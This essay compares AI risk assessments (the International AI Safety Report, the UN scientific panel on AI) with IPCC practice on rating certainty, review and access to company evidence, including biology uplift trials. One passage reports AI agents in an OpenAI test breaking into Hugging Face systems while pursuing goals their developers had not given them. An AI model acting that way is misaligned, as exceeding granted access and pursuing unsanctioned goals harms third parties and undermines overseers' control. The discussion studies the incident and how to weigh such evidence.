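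Studies conflict on whether AI models help people acquire biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report cites one recent uplift study that found substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring such a weapon. It also cites earlier studies that found small effects or none, but notes that these used older models and had few, possibly unrepresentative participants. The source for the finding of substantial help is Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 4. The report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so an attentive reader can see that Anthropic was assessing its own product.

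The sentence about substantially more help than the internet alone mentions "controlled studies", in the plural, and cites three sources. The section describes only one of them, Anthropic's document, as reporting a trial with people. Another is the benchmark with the 94% result. The writers may have had good reasons for favouring the newer study, such as the better models it tested, but they do not say how they weighed it against the earlier ones.

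### An illustration of a traceable account

Under the IPCC's guidance, Bengio and colleagues would have had to rate the evidence and agreement and explain both ratings. The account below illustrates what that might look like. It draws only on the evidence in their biology section, but they did not write it.

> *Illustration.* Novices using the leading AI systems of 2025 without safeguards do better at tasks that stand in for developing a biological weapon than novices with only the internet (*low confidence*). The evidence is limited. Many benchmarks show that AI systems now equal or exceed experts in relevant knowledge, but a beginner may be unable to use the answers a system gives. Few studies have tested people. The most recent found substantial help, but it comes from a company assessing its own model. Earlier studies found little or none, but they were small and their models are out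 of date. For legal and safety reasons, researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and developers withhold some results. Agreement is medium. Experts broadly accept that AI systems make relevant information easier to find and understand, but they disagree about how much this matters when people must also obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures. The confidence rating gives studies of people more weight than benchmarks. Confidence is low rather than medium because better models and weaker methods could each explain why the newest study differs from the others. The finding is reported despite low confidence because the possible harm is very great. It gives only a direction because the evidence does not support an estimate of size. A large independent trial could raise or lower the rating.

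The account is short, and most of it is already in the report. It adds the two ratings, the relative weight of benchmarks and human studies, and the rejected alternative. Other experts might choose different ratings. Under the 2010 guidance, for example, someone who rated agreement as low would have to drop the confidence term and report only "limited evidence, low agreement".

The exercise also separates claims that the summary combines. The claim that AI systems do well on benchmarks in this field could carry high confidence. The claim that they help novices deserves low confidence, given the evidence available in December 2025. For the question that worries governments most, whether an attack has become more probable, the report could have given only the ratings for evidence and agreement, because much of the relevant information is classified.

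### What a larger trial found

An independent test of the account appeared on 18 February 2026, fifteen days after the report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that models virus production.

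| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the five tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five combined | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better. On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse, but only nine people completed the sequence. The interval runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate, so the result is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

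Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses more of the data. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. However, they decided on the combined analysis after the trial, when low completion rates had weakened the planned one. Such choices deserve less trust than those fixed in advance, even when researchers make them in good faith.

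In IPCC terms, a probability of 85.5% is "likely". If the uncertainty around the 1.4-fold estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well, the probability that AI more than doubles success on a typical task is about 13%, or "unlikely". Because the model cannot account for everything particular to one laboratory and one group of students, a cautious team might move both figures towards 50%. IPCC authors made a similar adjustment when they relabelled a 90% range for sea level as "likely".

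The illustrative account holds up fairly well. Its direction is probably right, and the trial supports giving benchmarks less weight than studies of people, as the account does. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their performance on biology benchmarks, yet the models gave novices only modest help. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

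The trial does more to weaken the report's statement that AI provides "substantially" more help than the internet. That statement referred to other tasks, so the trial does not refute it, but the report would now have to explain why it gives more weight to Anthropic's study than to a larger one from outside the companies. The phrase "could not rule out" needs no revision, because it was true before the trial and would still be true if the AI group had done twice as well or half as well.

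With the new evidence, the account could raise its evidence rating to medium and state that AI systems of mid-2025 likely gave novices some help with laboratory tasks of this kind (*medium confidence*). On the stricter reading of the 2010 guidance, it could use only one of the two terms, "likely" or "medium confidence".

Hong and colleagues summarise their result as the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is a reasonable description of a 1.4-fold effect, but whether an increase is substantial depends on what the task is for. A teacher might think little of a class doing 1.4 times as well, while a government might worry about the same ratio among people trying to make a weapon. An assessment that used "substantial" in a key finding would need to define it, preferably before the results came in.

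The trial was also limited in scope by design. It tested novices working alone for eight weeks, whereas a real group could share the work and take longer. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise, so an account based on the trial should not extend its rating to experts.

### How long a rating would last

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, so its models were about six months old when Hong and colleagues published the results. Bengio and colleagues had criticised earlier uplift studies for becoming outdated quickly, and the same criticism applies to this one.

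AI models are improving quickly. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% correctly, and the best model in August 2025 answered about 26%. Over roughly a year, the software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time also grew longer, from tasks that take a person 18 minutes to tasks that take more than two hours. The trial showed that such gains do not translate directly into help for a novice in a laboratory, but it would be rash to assume that they provide no help.

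A confidence rating based on the trial should therefore apply only to the models it tested. The 2010 guidance already lets authors state the assumptions behind a finding, so they could give medium confidence for "AI systems available in mid-2025" and low confidence for the systems people use now. The account should explain that the second rating is lower because of the age of the evidence rather than a flaw in the study.

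The result is not necessarily a minimum for the help a novice could get from current AI products. Newer models may be more helpful, and people may become better at using AI than the participants, who were students with four hours of training. However, the participants used versions without safety filters, and developers have added filters to some of their public models, so a novice using a current product could be refused. An honest account would include these influences and the fact that nobody has measured their combined effect.

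A finding about AI can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake, because the systems it describes have been replaced. IPCC authors rarely have this problem. New research can change their estimate of climate sensitivity, but the climate's response to carbon dioxide does not change between one report and the next. If ratings of AI findings had expiry dates, readers would at least know when to stop relying on them. The International AI Safety Report could state, for instance, that any finding about what AI can help people do lapses to "limited evidence" after a year unless someone repeats the study with newer models.

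In the foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio explained that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year, and that significant changes sometimes occur within weeks. If the full report rated each main finding, the updates could show which ratings had gone up or down and why. At present, a reader has to compare paragraphs and guess whether "mixed" evidence in one document is stronger or weaker than "preliminary" evidence in another.

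Updates leave less time for review. In the first, the secretariat and writers thanked five named people for comments and feedback, and also listed the panel and senior advisers. In the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), they thanked three. All eight are also listed as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. A few well-chosen readers may be enough for a short document, but more people should probably check a change to an important rating.

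The organisers do not appear to have announced a date for a third edition. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* shows that they announced the second edition in November 2025, expecting to publish it in early 2026 before the summit in India. The UK government has withdrawn its page for the first edition and directs readers to the report's website for future editions. The government's published commitment to Bengio as chair covered only 2025.

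The next edition will be the first full one that can consider the trial by Hong and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped to fund another uplift study whose results were pending. That description could fit this trial. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, is also listed as an informal reviewer, so the writers may have known that results were coming, but they could not have cited them under their December deadline. An IPCC-style account could have named the pending study as the evidence most likely to change the rating.

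## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and the proposals for an IPCC for AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) observes that people often compare the panel to the IPCC. Both assess existing research for governments without recommending policies. But the UN panel has 40 members, while the IPCC has several hundred authors, and the panel publishes its findings without asking governments to approve them. Its first report does not define terms for levels of certainty and does not describe any outside review.

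### Mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, after negotiations between governments. Its creation fulfilled a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, according to the panel's UN website. The panel must publish a summary report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. It may also publish thematic briefs on narrower subjects.

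The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) takes this to exclude military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. This distinction may be hard to apply, because evidence that an AI system helps a novice grow a virus is relevant to both military and criminal use. Governments decided what the scientists could assess before the work began, as they do with the outlines of IPCC reports.

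The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three years, on the basis of their expertise. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They may still work for an AI company. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content.

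### The first publications

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. The members met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They present the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation comes after publication. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

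The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but readers do not learn which findings its own members disagreed on.

A few days of outside review would probably have caught some mistakes. The table gives four.

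| Claim in the Preliminary Report | Problem |
|---|---|
| Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 (executive summary) | A later section gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940 |
| AI tools have brought gains in education when they were well designed and teachers were prepared | The only source cited is a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops |
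| Experts expect AI to contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030 | A footnote describes the 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes |
| Language tools for African healthcare still have major problems | Two of the references have different authors and titles but the same web address |

None of these is as serious as the date for the Himalayan glaciers. But the laptop study, like the WWF report in that case, is a real source cited for a claim it cannot support.

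The lack of a certainty scale also makes it easier for the UN panel to leave its claims unreconciled. The panel contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with effects near zero in Denmark. It calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so institutions may not explain the difference. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel also says that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. If it had needed to rate its confidence in the claim about institutions, it would have had to reconcile that claim with this statement.

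The panel also writes that studies "show" that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but it cites none of them in that passage. It adds in the same sentence that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February found a modest and uncertain benefit for novices in the laboratory.

The panel handles uncertainty better when it discusses productivity. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel describes an expert elicitation in which economists, AI researchers and others forecast growth under different assumptions about how fast AI improves. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of progress, because they disagreed about how labour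 markets would absorb AI. Readers can therefore see that better forecasts of AI progress would do little to narrow the range of growth estimates.

### A brief on one incident

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that during a test its AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

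The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the brief an "advance unedited version". It says that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, but names no outside expert who reviewed the brief. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable. The same caution applies to the IPCC's low-confidence projections of sea level.

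The press release also contains the much less cautious statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". News reports repeated it, and it carries no statement of confidence. An IPCC team would probably have rated three claims separately:

- These agents pursued a goal that their developers had not given them. The brief describes this as a documented example, in passages that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes.
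- Current training methods can produce agents with such goals. A few well-documented cases would be enough to support this, because "can" does not say how often it happens.
- Present safeguards will fail against more capable agents. This is a forecast, and one incident is weak evidence for it, especially since the panel's own "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity.

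Bengio made a similar distinction on the day the brief appeared. The Straits Times reports that he wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" and still disagree about. Labeling each finding as one or the other would bring the panel much closer to the IPCC's practice.

### A council of states

Before governments settled the panel's form, some researchers wanted to give them a say over its text. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, set out a design for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They were responding to a draft resolution from March 2025. Their plan had four parts:

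- An Advisory Council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the choice of experts and the final annual report.
- An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would write that report. None could have current ties to government or industry.
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. They would report every six months, and more often on urgent topics. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry.
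- Separate councils for industry and civil society would comment on drafts. Each could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed.

Any state on the Advisory Council could also add a footnote recording its dissent. Changing the experts' wording would require the agreement of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted. Morse and colleagues thought this would produce reports faster than the IPCC's consensus rule. They compared their council to the ones that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy.

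These rules would have changed the outcome in Brussels in 2007, when objections by China and Saudi Arabia led to the deletion of a confidence rating. The authors' rating of "very high confidence" would have stayed in the summary, and the two governments could have recorded their disagreement underneath.

But a large majority could do things under this plan that no group of governments can do at the IPCC. Twenty-seven states could overrule the experts, and the new wording would not have to agree with the working groups' reports. The experts would have no right to a footnote, although in Brussels it was the authors who wanted one. Fourteen states could block the whole report, which would give them bargaining power. Requiring the wording to agree with the working groups' reports and giving the experts a right to a footnote would fix the first two problems.

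Morse and colleagues also wanted the experts to include "all credible positions", partly to show how uncertain a question is. This would make disagreement visible, but a list of positions does not show how much evidence supports each one. Readers could easily give a view supported by one study the same weight as a view supported by twenty.

The 40 seats on the panel that governments created belong to individual experts. Velasco and colleagues, who wrote for the United Nations University, describe an older body that also works without line-by-line approval, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which dates from 1955. Thirty-one states nominate experts, who assess the effects of radiation but set no standards. Other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use their findings to write standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with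 preserving the committee's neutrality, but note that the committee can respond slowly to new issues.

### Whether years are too long

A common argument against an IPCC for AI is that the evidence would be out of date before publication. Velasco and colleagues want faster reporting cycles for this reason, and Morse and colleagues proposed reports every six months. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would grow by a factor of about three to eight during a one-year delay.

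| Time between evidence and publication | Growth with a 7-month doubling time | Growth with a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

An IPCC report takes roughly three years, which would clearly be too long for a finding about what AI agents can do. Even a half-yearly report could describe systems whose range had since roughly doubled or tripled. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so a UN body can work quickly on a narrow subject.

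Some findings should last longer than those about capabilities. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at mathematics than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm. A newer chatbot might give better answers, but students who let it do the work may still learn less. The panel could reassess such findings once a year and use short briefs for findings about capabilities.

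The objection is therefore strong against the IPCC's timetable but much weaker against its rules on certainty. Defining "likely" takes no longer in a brief than in a 3,000-page report. Review does take time, but the mistakes in the Preliminary Report suggest that errors get through without it. Two weeks of review might be enough for a short brief. If an urgent brief could not wait, the panel could publish it first, invite comments, and then issue a corrected version with replies. Morse and colleagues proposed something similar, in which working groups would release preliminary drafts before the final reports. The July report could serve as a first draft for 2027.

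### Evidence that developers keep

IPCC authors mostly assess research whose methods and data other scientists can examine. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI often cannot do this, because private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Some ways to check for dishonest behaviour also require access to a model's internal workings.

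Selective publication can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a company runs ten independent safety tests, and an unsafe model would pass each one by luck one time in five. The chance that the unsafe model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the company publishes only a test that the model passed, outsiders may find nothing wrong with that test and still wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

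Morse and colleagues would have dealt with this partly through their industry council, since companies know the most about their own systems and may share more in regular meetings. After the panel's September brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies and government safety institutes to engage with its work, dpa-AFX reports. Such contact could help the panel find evidence it would otherwise miss, but it would not help readers check that evidence, and the companies would still decide what to share.

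A better remedy is to let independent reviewers see the company's full test record under a confidentiality agreement. They could then report how many tests the company ran and whether it published a fair selection, without revealing details that might help an attacker. This would adapt the IPCC's rule on unpublished sources to material that cannot be shared freely.

Until reviewers have such access, the panel could state in each written account whether anyone outside the company has checked the evidence. It might also rule that evidence only the company has seen cannot count as "robust". Companies would then have a reason to open their records, because their safety claims would otherwise get a lower rating.

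### Preprints and unsettled concepts

AI research also lacks the long published record that IPCC authors can use. The UN panel's section on measuring AI capabilities cites 17 sources. It lists ten as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, four as journal articles or conference papers, and three as official or institutional web pages. The peer-reviewed share is about 24%, compared with 59% for Working Group II's references in the assessment before the one with the glacier error. This is one short section, though, and some of the preprints may have appeared in journals later.

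Velasco and colleagues argue that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described an early stage of science in which researchers have many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. If researchers also disagree about which tests count as evidence, a panel could struggle to rate the evidence at all.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the IPCC's terms also cover unsettled science and its authors may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. Governments can learn more from a low rating than from an unrated sentence, and they could use a list of low ratings to decide which research to fund. When researchers disagree about a method, such as whether a benchmark is evidence of practical skill, the panel could explain the disagreement and give the rating that follows from each view.

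A small field also makes agreement harder to interpret. Bengio leads both international assessments, and Balaraman Ravindran, another member of the UN panel, is a co-author of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The panel cites that report for several claims about risk, including the point about companies designing their own tests. If both bodies reach the same conclusion, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments, much as with the IPCC's climate sensitivity chapter and the Sherwood study.

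### Bargaining over findings

Governments might weaken or delete inconvenient findings, as they did at some IPCC approval sessions. Velasco and colleagues list this among the IPCC's trade-offs, along with the time approval takes. The stakes could be at least as high for AI, where a sentence about the dangers of open models could affect a country's leading companies.

Removing governments also has a drawback, because they may then be less likely to use the assessments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, describes a "fragile equilibrium". Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but their assessments also have to suit political realities if governments are to use them. Morse and colleagues likewise expected states to pay more attention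 to a report they had helped approve.

The IPCC's experience only partly supports this, since the United States approved the 2018 summary without endorsing all its findings. Delegates' questions have sometimes made the wording more precise, but governments can ask questions without having a veto. The UN panel could send them a draft, invite written comments, and publish these with its replies. A government that wanted a weaker sentence would then have to give its reasons in public, and the experts could refuse the change.

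### What the panel could adopt without governments

The UN panel had full discretion over the content of its first report, so it could adopt several IPCC practices by its own decision. The International AI Safety Report could do the same.

| Practice | Who could introduce it | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms for certainty | The panel alone | A page of definitions and some training |
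| Written accounts of main findings | The panel alone | About 200 words for each finding |
| Published comments and replies | The panel alone | A review period and staff to organise it |
| Review editors | The panel, preferably with outsiders choosing them | Two or three people who take no part in writing |
| Footnotes for members who disagree | The panel alone | A rule that the majority cannot remove them |
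| Government approval of the text | Governments together | A council or assembly with voting rules |
| Guaranteed access to companies' test records | Governments with authority over the companies | Laws, and reviewers whom both sides trust |

Defined terms and written accounts should come first because they take little work and give reviewers something specific to challenge. The accounts would add about 2,000 words to a brief with ten main findings, and could go in an annex.

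Answering comments would take more work, but probably a reasonable amount. If a draft drew 1,000 comments and each reply took ten minutes, the panel would need about 167 hours, or just over four hours for each member. It would also need more than three people to help with drafting. An IPCC Working Group's support unit is at least four times that size.

The panel should not follow the IPCC in letting its co-chairs help choose the review editors. National science academies could nominate them instead. The editors should also check a sample of citations against the sources. IPCC review editors do not have to do this, and it would have exposed the laptop study.

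Company records are harder to obtain because the panel can only request them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so an international agreement on access would achieve little unless those two governments took part.
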